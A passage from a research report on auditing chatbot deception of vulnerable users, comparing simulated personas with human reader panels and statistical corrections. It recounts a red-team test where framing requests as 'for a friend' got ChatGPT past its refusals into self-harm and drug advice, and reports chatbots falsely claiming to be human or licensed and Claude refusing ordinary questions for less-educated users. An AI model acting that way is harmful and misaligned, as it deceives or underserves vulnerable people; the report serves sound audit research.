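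That argument is incomplete, because the usual training method doesn't reward a model for ignoring minorities. Suppose 70% of the relevant texts continue in one way and 30% in another, and the model gives the first a probability of *q*. Its average penalty is

−0.7 × ln *q* − 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = 0.7. A model that learned this perfectly would reproduce both continuations in the right proportions. The narrowing must therefore also come from something else, such as a prompt too vague to identify the smaller group, or later training that teaches the model to give answers people approve of. Wang and colleagues made no claim about such later training. They found that making the output more random reduced the problem but did not remove it.

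Digital twins still vary too little, even when given hundreds of facts about each person. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins were also closer to simulations based on demographics alone than to the people they stood for. Too little variation within groups and too much difference between them can occur together, and both raise η². If every simulated 70-year-old gives the same answer and every simulated 30-year-old gives a different one, age appears to explain all the variation in their answers.

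Zhang and Ma warn that putting "65 years old" in a prompt may also introduce retirement, poor health or a lower income, because these often appear together in text. If a simulated 65-year-old misreads an answer about pensions and a simulated 35-year-old doesn't, the auditor can't tell whether age, retirement or income caused the difference. With real people, the auditor can compare older adults who still work with those who have retired.

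### Older-adult personas and missing group gaps

Direct tests of older-adult personas are rare, and they don't all show a problem. Wang and colleagues studied 16 groups, including Baby Boomers (aged 59 to 77). They name Generation Z (aged 18 to 26), but not Boomers, among the groups whose simulated answers most often resembled outsiders' imitations. The models showed no such tendency on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, but Wang and colleagues tried these tasks only with personas based on gender or race. Comprehension questions are also constrained, so stereotyping may be a smaller problem there than in open conversation. The study can't show this for older readers, however, and over-comprehension would remain a problem either way.

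*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System Trust*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), also found no invented age gap. They had 500 digital twins complete a questionnaire on distrust of the health care system and compared their answers with those of 400 Philadelphia jurors in an earlier study. Distrust did not differ significantly by age, gender or education in either sample. This contrasts with Chen and colleagues' results, possibly because these twins were given far more information than a few demographic details.

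The twins' answers also varied less than the jurors' on all ten statements. On the statement "I receive high-quality medical care from the health care system", the twins scored 1.42 out of 5 for distrust and the jurors scored 2.64. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference between the samples, because the jurors were not the people the twins copied and had answered about two decades earlier. But if simulated patients trust hospitals too much, an audit may overestimate how readily real patients believe a chatbot that speaks for a hospital.

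None of these studies had older people and simulated older people read the same AI answer. Seshadri and colleagues came closest. They included real customers aged 55 and over, but compared every age group with the same simulated customer, which was not assigned an age.

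## Tests of deployed chatbots with invented vulnerable users

Auditors can test what a chatbot says without measuring how readers understand it. Researchers write messages as a 13-year-old or a newcomer with little English might, send them to a deployed chatbot and score the replies. In some tests, a language model writes the messages. These tests can show that a chatbot gives certain users false information, leaves out a warning or claims to be human, but they can't show what those users would believe afterwards, because no real users take part.

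### Three invented 13-year-olds

The best-known test of this kind is *Fake Friend* (2025), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and talked to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for up to two hours per account. When ChatGPT refused a request, they said the answer was "for a friend" or "for a presentation", and it then answered.

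They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use, and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand. They judged 638 replies (53%) harmful, meaning that they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Of those, 297 also suggested a follow-up, such as a more personal plan.

The 53% is not a rate of deception, because a dangerous reply can be true. Instructions for hiding drunkenness at school may harm a 13-year-old without giving them a false belief. Some replies came closer to deception. Within two minutes, ChatGPT advised Bridget on how to hurt herself "safely", which implies that a safe way exists.

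The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), the chatbot typically gave a warning before a detailed plan. Missing warnings were therefore a smaller problem than readers might infer from the headline figure. An auditor who checks only for a warning would pass many of these replies. A teenager may take the plan more seriously than the warning, but the test included no teenagers, so it could not measure this.

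The figure also provides little evidence about the effect of age. The API requests did not come from the teenagers' accounts, so the model had the user's age only when a prompt mentioned it. The researchers would have had to send the same prompts from adult accounts as well to find out whether ChatGPT responds differently to a 13-year-old. They also chose the prompts to probe for harm, so the 53% doesn't apply to teenagers' ordinary conversations.

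OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model a day after the report came out. In October 2025 the Center published a follow-up that tested both models on 120 prompts through the API. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT has safeguards the API lacks, and that the test did not reflect improvements OpenAI had made that month.

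The first objection is sound, since children use the app and not the API. The second would apply to almost any outside audit, because companies update their models faster than outsiders can test them and publish the results.

### Claims to be human or to hold a licence

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, looked more directly at deception. In 2025 its testers posed as teenagers on three companion apps, Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. They reported that the companions routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers in the apps. The organisation rated the apps an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. That rating is an overall expert judgement, not a share of failed prompts, so an auditor can't use it to work out how often a companion claims to be real or to have feelings.

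The makers of Replika and Nomi replied that their apps are for adults only. When Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini chatbot "high risk" for children and teenagers, Google said the assessment seemed to refer to features that users under 18 can't reach, but that it couldn't be sure because it hadn't seen the questions. Testers can prevent this kind of dispute by publishing their prompts, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did.

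In April 2025 the news site 404 Media also reported that therapist characters created by users on Instagram had told a reporter they were licensed and made up licence numbers. Tests with invented users work best for express claims like this. "I am a licensed psychologist" has a plain meaning and is false whoever reads it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. An auditor therefore needs much less evidence about readers than for an answer that misleads by implication.

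### Users described as less educated or less fluent

Chatbots may also give a worse answer to the same question when the user seems less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B. The invented users included Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The study used 1,000 questions from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

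On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. Another experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
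|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell 2.4 points when the invented American user had less education and 25.5 points when the Iranian user did. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama scored much lower with every biography than with none, even when the user was a highly educated American, so most of its loss seems to come from having a biography in the prompt. An auditor should therefore compare a chatbot's results for a vulnerable user with its results for another described user, not just with its results when no user is described.

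Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted as failures to give the correct answer. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, although it told everyone else. A refusal deprives the user of information but is less likely than a wrong answer to create a false belief, so a deception audit should count the two separately.

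Claude seems to have treated the biography as a character to play, which may also explain some of the errors. Asked about investing, it wrote that "in my village" people do not worry about such matters, and it answered a question about monkeys in mock broken English. If so, some of its wrong answers were guesses at what Alexei would say rather than answers meant for him. The researchers also concede that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

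### Evidence from newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their work at a conference in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024. No one appears to have published a direct replication on newer models by December 2026. Two studies from autumn 2026 address related questions.

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models from four companies how to stop smoking. The questions came from 12 invented users aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, who described themselves as novice, informed or expert. Each user asked each of four questions five times. A program then searched the replies for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms, health risks and prescription medicines.

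Every model named prescription medicines least often in replies to the 16-year-olds. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of these replies and 88% of replies to the 68-year-olds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 15% and 75%. Leaving them out is partly defensible because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents who want to stop smoking, though a chatbot can name a medicine and explain why it isn't the first choice at 16. The program searched only for the medicines' names, so it did not distinguish recommendations from warnings.

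Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices, the opposite of the 2024 results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.2 of the seven facts and experts 2.7. In one reply, it gave a 40-year-old lung specialist only two. Such an answer may not mislead a specialist who already knows the rest, but it could mislead someone who falsely claims expertise. The experts and novices also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise alone may not explain the gap.

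Yousefi and colleagues then added an instruction to give every user the same core facts. In every model, the gap between age groups in how often it named medicines shrank to 10 percentage points or less. But Grok 4.3's replies became much shorter, and the share of its replies that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63% on questions not about pregnancy. A company that uses such an instruction to fix one omission should check whether it has caused another.

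The second study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested how chatbots respond to weak English. It used real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at several levels of fluency. Another model rated the quality of replies from 34 open models on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each point that an aspect of the request's English, such as vocabulary or organisation, improved on a four-point scale. The effect is small but consistent. The replies were drafts and summaries, so the study doesn't show that people with weak English get more false answers.

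### Benchmarks with simulated children

ChildSafe, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models), uses simulated users, which can react to what a chatbot says, unlike a fixed list of prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) had a language model play children aged 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 and 15–17. The youngest wrote short messages with a small vocabulary and more random wording. Their prompt told them to misspell words and added, "You trust everything it says." Each simulated child exchanged five turns with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of safety.

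The average score was 0.715 with the youngest children and 0.797 with those aged 9–11. Murali and colleagues call this a drop of 11.5%, but 0.715 is about 10% below 0.797. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which was stricter for younger children. For example, the phrase "meet up" counted as high-risk in a reply to a six-year-old but not in one to a 16-year-old.

One conversation comes close to deception by omission. A simulated child with a stomach ache, who did not want to tell her mother, asked which medicine would make it "stop forever". DeepSeek named two common remedies and said to follow the instructions on the bottle. Its answer was accurate but, unlike GPT-5's, left out the advice a young child most needed, which was to tell an adult.

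Murali and colleagues compared the simulated children's language with transcribed child speech from the CHILDES database, not with real children's messages to chatbots, of which they say no large collection exists. They found no statistically significant differences in sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but this doesn't prove that the two match. They claim only that the simulated language is plausible, and even that is doubtful in places. In one published sample, the simulated 15- to 17-year-old answers a request for help with fractions by saying it is "happy to assist", as if it were the chatbot.

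The instruction to trust everything also fixes in advance how much the invented user trusts the chatbot, which an audit should measure. In the word-guessing experiment with robots, older children became more sceptical of a partner that made mistakes.

*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests more models, but with single prompts instead of conversations. It gave 47 open models 1,283 prompts for ages 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18. Xing and colleagues adapted some prompts from an earlier benchmark, *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), and had GPT-3.5 write others, but their description of the sources accounts for only 883 of the 1,283. Child psychologists reviewed the adapted prompts. Three of them also rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed well with those of the model that did the scoring. Xing and colleagues describe no check against messages from real children.

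A 2023 version of Llama 2 had the best average score, 4.61 out of 5. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, so the benchmark may partly reward saying little. The scores cover qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age. Neither SproutBench nor ChildSafe measures whether a child would form a false belief.

### Simulating the speaker and simulating the reader

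All these tests imitate how a member of the group would ask a question and record the chatbot's reply. A deception audit also has to find out what a member of the group would believe after reading that reply. As with simulated language learners, a model's ability to write like a member of the group is not evidence that it reads like one. Shen and colleagues found that age-specific limits changed the language of simulated children more easily than their memory or visual reasoning.

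In an experiment from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 online workers read chatbots' replies to a student who had asked for search terms on a topic but stated something false about it. The workers rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after reading. Some replies called the statement wrong, while others corrected it indirectly, for example by calling it an oversimplification.

An auditor reading the replies would record that the chatbot corrected the mistake, whether indirectly or explicitly. But English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after an indirect correction and 46.7% of the time after an explicit one. One reason may be length, since replies to such requests averaged 47 lines and the correction took up only two or three. Some of the other ratings were in the middle of the scale, so not all of them show that the participant was misled.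 The participants were general adult workers, many of them used to evaluating AI, so the figures could be worse for people who read poorly.

The following invented case passes the first kind of test and fails the second. An auditor writes to a chatbot as Lan, who is 74 and grew up in Vietnam: "I take pill for blood pressure. Now pressure is good. My sister say I can stop pill. Where I read about this?" The chatbot replies:

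> It's wonderful that your readings have improved, and your sister raises a point many patients consider. Some people do eventually discontinue medication under supervision, although abrupt cessation is generally inadvisable without consulting your prescriber. Try searching for "hypertension deprescribing".

The auditor finds no false statements in the reply, no missing warning and no claim to be a person or a doctor. A fluent 40-year-old who asks the same question gets the same facts, so the reply passes.

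The auditor then shows it to 100 older Vietnamese speakers with limited English. An interviewer asks them in Vietnamese whether Lan can stop taking her pills today. They can answer "yes", "not before she asks her doctor", "the reply doesn't say" or "I don't know". Another 100 read a plain version: "Do not stop the pills before you ask your doctor." Suppose 40 people say "yes" after the original and 10 after the plain version. The original has a misled rate of 40% and a net rate of 30 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Many readers understood "wonderful" and "your sister raises a point" but not "abrupt cessation" or "inadvisable", the words the reply used for its warning.

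A reply can also fail a test but mislead few readers. Suppose a pirate character in a role-playing app tells a 16-year-old that he is a real man with a real ship. The reply fails any test for false claims to be human. But if 100 users of that age read it in the app and 98 know they are talking to a program, its misled rate is at most 2%.

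## Combining a small human panel with simulated readers

An auditor can use a simulated reader that understands more than real readers do, as long as its errors are measured against their answers. The auditor treats the simulated answers as predictions and uses the human answers to correct them. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). The name dates from 2023, but Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976 and used to combine a small survey with information about the whole population.

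### Adding back the difference

Suppose a chatbot has given 2,000 answers about medicines, each warning that some people should not take the drug. An auditor wants to know how often adults who read poorly finish an answer believing the drug is safe for everyone.

1. A simulated reader reads all 2,000 answers and judges whether each drug is safe for everyone. It forms the false belief after 100 of them, or 5%.
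2. The auditor picks 150 of the answers at random. A different member of the target group reads each one and answers the same question. Of these 150 people, 36 (24%) hold the false belief.
3. The auditor looks up the simulated results for the same 150 answers. Nine of them (6%) misled the simulated reader.
4. On these answers, the simulated rate is too low by 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points. The auditor adds this difference to the simulated rate for all 2,000 answers and gets 5 + 18 = 23%.

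As a formula,

corrected rate = average of *f* over all the outputs + average of (*y* − *f*) over the subset,

where *f* is 1 if an output misleads the simulated reader and 0 if it doesn't, and *y* is the same for the human reader.

The result is right on average however bad the simulation is, as long as the auditor chooses the 150 answers at random and the panel represents the target group. For example, if the simulated reader never made a mistake, the calculation would be 0% + (24% − 0%), which is the panel's own result.

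Correcting the panel's rate with the 2,000 simulated readings lowers it by only one point. The simulated reader was misled by 6% of the answers in the subset and 5% of those in the full set, so the subset may have been a little harder, and the correction allows for that.

### How many readers the simulation saves

The saving depends on whether the same answers mislead simulated and human readers. If five of the nine answers that misled the simulated reader also misled the person who read them, the correlation *r* between simulated and human results is 0.19.

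| Method | Estimated misled rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reader alone | 5% | ±1.0 points |
| Panel alone | 24% | ±6.8 |
| Panel with the full difference added back | 23% | ±7.2 |
| Panel with the best weighting | 23.7% | ±6.7 |

Using the simulated reader alone gives the smallest margin of error but by far the worst estimate, because the margin covers only chance and not the model's errors. Digital twins have the same weakness. Peng and colleagues calculated that the average answer from well over a thousand twins was about as accurate as an average from 10 people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to find how many simulated answers an analyst can use before the margin becomes misleadingly small.

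Adding back the full difference gives a slightly larger margin than ignoring the simulation, because the correlation is so low that the simulated results add more noise than they remove. Giving them less weight fixes this. With yes-or-no results, the best weighting means taking the panel's false-belief rate separately for answers that did and didn't mislead the simulated reader, then averaging the two rates by each group's share of the full set. In the subset the panel read, people formed the false belief after 5 of the 9 answers that misled the simulated reader (55.6%) and 31 of the 141 that didn't (22.0%). Those groups make up 5% and 95% of the full set, so the estimate is 0.05 × 55.6% + 0.95 × 22.0% = 23.7%.

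A short derivation shows how much the best weighting can save. Let *σ<sub>y</sub>* and *σ<sub>f</sub>* be the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and let λ be the weight on the simulation. If there are so many simulated results that their average is practically exact, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(*σ<sub>y</sub>*² − 2λ*rσ<sub>y</sub>σ<sub>f</sub>* + λ²*σ<sub>f</sub>*²) ÷ *n*.

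This variance is smallest when λ = *rσ<sub>y</sub>* ÷ *σ<sub>f</sub>*, where it equals *σ<sub>y</sub>*²(1 − *r*²) ÷ *n*. A panel without a simulation has a variance of *σ<sub>y</sub>*² ÷ *n*. Adding the simulation therefore makes a panel of *n* readers as precise as a panel of *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) readers without one.

At a correlation of *r* = 0.2, a panel of 150 is equivalent to 150 ÷ 0.96 = 156 readers, which saves the auditor the cost of recruiting six people. At *r* = 0.5, it is equivalent to 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200. An auditor would need a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the panel.

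Over-comprehension makes even an *r* of 0.5 hard to reach. In the example, only nine answers misled the simulated reader. Even if all nine had also misled people, *r* would be only 0.45. An auditor can avoid this limit by asking the model for the probability that each answer misleads a member of the group, instead of a yes or no.

Having only one human reader per answer also limits what the simulation can add, because each result depends heavily on who reads the answer. Suppose half the answers mislead 8% of the group and the other half mislead 40%. A simulation that knew the exact rate for every answer would have a correlation of only 0.37 with individual readers' results, and adding it to a panel of 150 readers would make the estimate as precise as one from about 174 readers alone. The best item correlation that Balog and Bakken found with Norwegian pupils was 0.455. A simulation that matched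 the answers' true rates that well would have a correlation of about 0.17 with individual results, and the panel would be equivalent to about 154 readers.

The auditor also has to estimate the best weight from the panel, and the estimate is poor when the panel is small. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that for data following a bell curve, the weighted correction improves on the panel alone only if *r* is above 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2). With 150 readers, *r* must be above 0.08, or above 0.12 if the auditor splits the panel in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other. With 40 readers, the two thresholds are 0.16 and 0.24. These are only rough guides for yes-or-no results, which don't follow a bell curve.

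Splitting the panel is still worthwhile because using the same readers for both steps tends to make the margin of error too small. In one of Mani and colleagues' tests, with 20 human-checked cases, intervals calculated without splitting contained the true value 87% of the time instead of 95%. The predictions in that test correlated with the truth at 0.81, much higher than an auditor could expect from simulated readers.

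### What the correction has saved in practice

Tests on real surveys show that the correction removes most of the bias but only slightly reduces the number of human answers needed. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers for each. Estimates from simulated answers alone were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the answers were generated. The best weighting reduced the average error to between 3% and 5% and increased the effective size of the human sample by 1% to 7% on average. Giving the simulated answers full weight reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43%.

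In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) found similarly small gains for 83 questions about Americans' health and opinions. Language models raised the effective sample size by just under 3%, while conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers raised it by about 7% to 12%. But an auditor usually has no earlier answers about a new chatbot to train a conventional model on, which gives language models an advantage. On one question, about people's own health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

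The most direct test is *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026). It used digital twins of 2,058 Americans in 12 psychology experiments, each comparing two versions of a question or scenario, and checked whether a twin could predict if its human counterpart would answer above or below the average for the version that person saw. The median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, enough to make a human sample as informative as one about 7% larger.

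Twins can reproduce the overall result of an experiment without predicting individual people's answers. In one experiment, participants saw the same choice described as a gain or a loss. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' overall effect went in the wrong direction. Matching a published average is therefore poor evidence that a simulation can replace some of the people in a study.

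Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins could make up the lost precision if each experiment had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. This would require a correlation of about 0.32, since *r*² must exceed the missing share of 10%. In 500 attempts at each of the 12 experiments, the twins never made up the loss. When the researchers assumed a much smaller study, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the twins made up the loss in 18% of attempts at the best experiment.

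These twins had to predict differences between people, while a simulated reader in an audit mainly has to predict differences between outputs. The savings in an audit could therefore be larger or smaller than these studies suggest.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes using human responses to calibrate a model and check that its estimates are close enough to human averages, then using the model to make many more estimates. The proposal excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation, which would rule out most audits of medical answers.

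### Corrections borrowed from another group

The correction would save much more if an auditor could measure it once, on people who are easy to recruit, and apply it to everyone else. But doing so would remove the guarantee that the result is right on average.

Suppose half of a panel reads well and half reads poorly:

| Group | Simulated rate | Real rate | Real minus simulated | Estimate with one shared correction |
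|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 6% | 10% | 4 points | 23% |
| Poor readers | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 27% |
| Both | 8% | 25% | 17 points | 25% |

The shared correction gives the right overall rate, but it is 13 points too high for good readers and 13 points too low for poor ones, which makes the real 30-point gap look like 4 points. Mozer shows that adding human answers does not reduce this kind of error. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, one correction for the whole sample reduced the error in six of seven subgroups but increased it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

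Wang and colleagues tried to transfer a correction from one population to another. They fitted it using an earlier survey in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans had estimated how negatively the other party saw them, then applied it to simulated answers for 1,387 other partisans. Nobody had asked the second group those questions, so the study can't show whether the correction worked for them.

The researchers could compare the corrected estimates only with the first group's answers. When they used 500 people's answers for the correction, the estimates from five of the six models came within 7 points of the first group's result, while the sixth stayed about 29 points away. Even the close matches prove little, because if a model gives similar simulated answers for both groups, adding the first group's correction will reproduce the first group's result whatever the second group thinks. When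 the researchers set the weight using answers from 115 people, adding simulated answers from any of the six models made the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone.

Tigre and Souto (2026) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that published corrections generally assume the simulated and target populations are the same. They distinguish a simulation of the wrong people from one that gives the wrong answers for the right people. Weighting can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires answers from real people.

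Tigre and Souto also tested the case where people's willingness to respond depends on the answer they would have given, and their 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. An audit could easily have this problem, because readers who find a text confusing may be more likely to give up before reaching the questions. Both the panel and the corrected estimate would then underestimate the misled rate.

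An auditor should therefore measure the correction separately for each target group, and again after a major update to the chatbot, because the new answers may mislead people in ways the simulated reader detects more or less reliably than before.

### When an output misleads the simulated reader

A common rule of thumb that avoids the arithmetic is to treat any output that misleads a simulated reader as a real problem, but not to assume that other outputs are safe, because simulated readers understand more than the people they simulate.

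The part about passing outputs is sound. In the medicine example, 31 of the 36 misled people (86%) had read an answer that did not mislead the simulated reader, so a company that approved every such answer would miss those cases.

The simulated reader's results are less reliable for answers that mislead it. In the same example, 56% of the answers that misled the simulated reader also misled the person who read them, compared with 22% of the others. The answers that misled the simulated reader deserve attention first, but many may be false alarms. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of language models on 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation.

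The rule assumes that the simulated reader tries to understand the text and fails. A stereotyped persona breaks that assumption. If the prompt tells the simulated reader which mistakes to make, as in DischargeBench, or to trust everything, as in ChildSafe, a false belief may come from the prompt rather than the text.

A model can also introduce a stereotype on its own. Suppose a chatbot tells an 80-year-old, "Your photos are safe in the cloud," and the simulated 80-year-old replies that she doesn't know what a cloud has to do with photos. The model may be repeating a familiar joke about older people, or it may equally be reproducing a textbook result, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did with organ donation. Simulated readers that forget facts at random, or that a program forces to make mistakes, also break the rule.

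Two further simulations help distinguish a problem in the text from a problem in the persona. The auditor gives the same persona a plain version of the output, and gives the original output to the model without a persona.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The original misleads the model even without a persona | The wording is confusing, or the model has made an ordinary error | Test on people first |
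| Only the persona is misled, and only by the original | The wording may be a problem for this group | Test on people next |
| The plain version also misleads the persona | The persona is probably acting out a stereotype | Rewrite the prompt and run it again |

These results help an auditor decide which outputs to show to people, an approach Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". None of them measures how often outputs mislead readers.

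### An audit protocol for one target group

This protocol uses simulated readers to find outputs worth rewriting and, where possible, to improve the estimate. The example is again adults who read poorly and ask a chatbot about medicines.

1. **Define the group.** The auditor decides who belongs to it and how to test this, for example with a reading test, and writes down the recruitment rules. A list of everyone invited, including those who don't respond, will show later whether many people dropped out.
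2. **Collect the outputs.** The auditor draws a random sample of the chatbot's answers to questions that members of the group have asked, in their own words. If no such records exist, people from the group can write the questions.
3. **Write the test.** This includes the false belief, the question that measures it, an "I don't know" option and the marking rules. The auditor also writes a plain version of each output that the panel will read.
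4. **Choose the simulated reader.** The auditor tries out models and prompts in a small pilot with real readers, asking for probabilities. The pilot readers count towards the cost of the audit, but their answers don't enter the final estimate. If the pilot suggests a correlation below about 0.1, the auditor should plan to report the panel's result alone.
5. **Run the simulation.** The chosen model reads every output, and the auditor stores the results before the panel begins.
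6. **Test people.** The auditor picks outputs at random and gives each to a different member of the group, preferably in person. Other members read the plain versions. If one person reads several outputs, the margin of error must allow for the fact that the same person's answers tend to be alike.
7. **Calculate the rates.** The auditor splits the panel to set the weight and calculates the corrected rate. The plan must state in advance whether the corrected rate or the panel's own rate will be the main result.
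8. **Look for more problems.** Extra readers test the outputs that misled the simulated reader but that the panel did not see. The company can rewrite the bad ones, but these results stay out of the estimate because the auditor did not choose the outputs at random.
9. **Report the result.** The report gives the misled rate with its interval, the rate for the plain versions and the share of "I don't know" answers. It also states how many people took part at each stage, which model simulated the readers, its correlation with the panel and the number of readers it saved.

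In the example, evaluators could report that the chatbot's answers misled 23.7% of low-literacy readers (95% interval 17% to 30%). If the plain versions misled 6% of another 150 readers, the net rate would be about 18 points (95% interval 10 to 25). The panel alone would give 24% (95% interval 17% to 31%), so readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on the simulation.

If the company needs a narrower interval, it has to recruit more people. An auditor covering several topics also has to divide the panel among them, with the most readers assigned to the topics where the simulation's errors vary most. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide the panel before collecting any human answers.

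### Legal standing

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a survey of simulated respondents counts as evidence of what consumers understand. The FTC's list of acceptable evidence and the FDA's guidance on label tests both predate such simulations and don't mention them.

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest that simulated respondents should help compare wordings and decide whether a human survey is worth running, "rather than serving as evidence". All three design surveys for lawsuits at the Brattle Group, a firm that provides expert witnesses, so they have a practical interest in what courts will accept and in human surveys continuing.

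American courts already have rules that a simulated survey would have to meet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, admits a consumer survey if it is relevant and follows accepted principles, a rule restated in *Reflex Media Inc v Successfulmatch*. Once the survey is admitted, disputes about its design and reliability affect how much weight it carries. The long-accepted principles are for questioning people, and none exist yet for questioning a language model in their place. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would also hold AI-generated evidence to the admissibility standard for expert testimony, according to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*.

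Courts are starting to face related questions. *Authors* (2026), a Mealey's report, describes a California copyright case in which authors argued in August 2026 that the judge should not exclude their expert for relying on a language model to run tests. The expert was studying whether an AI model had memorised the authors' works, so even a ruling in their favour would not settle whether a model can stand in for consumers.

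A corrected estimate should be easier to defend than a simulation alone, because its validity depends on a random sample of outputs and a panel of real people. An opponent can still challenge the recruitment or the questions, as in any case that relies on a survey. If the opponent objects to the simulation, the auditor can use the panel's result alone, which is almost as precise when *r* = 0.2.
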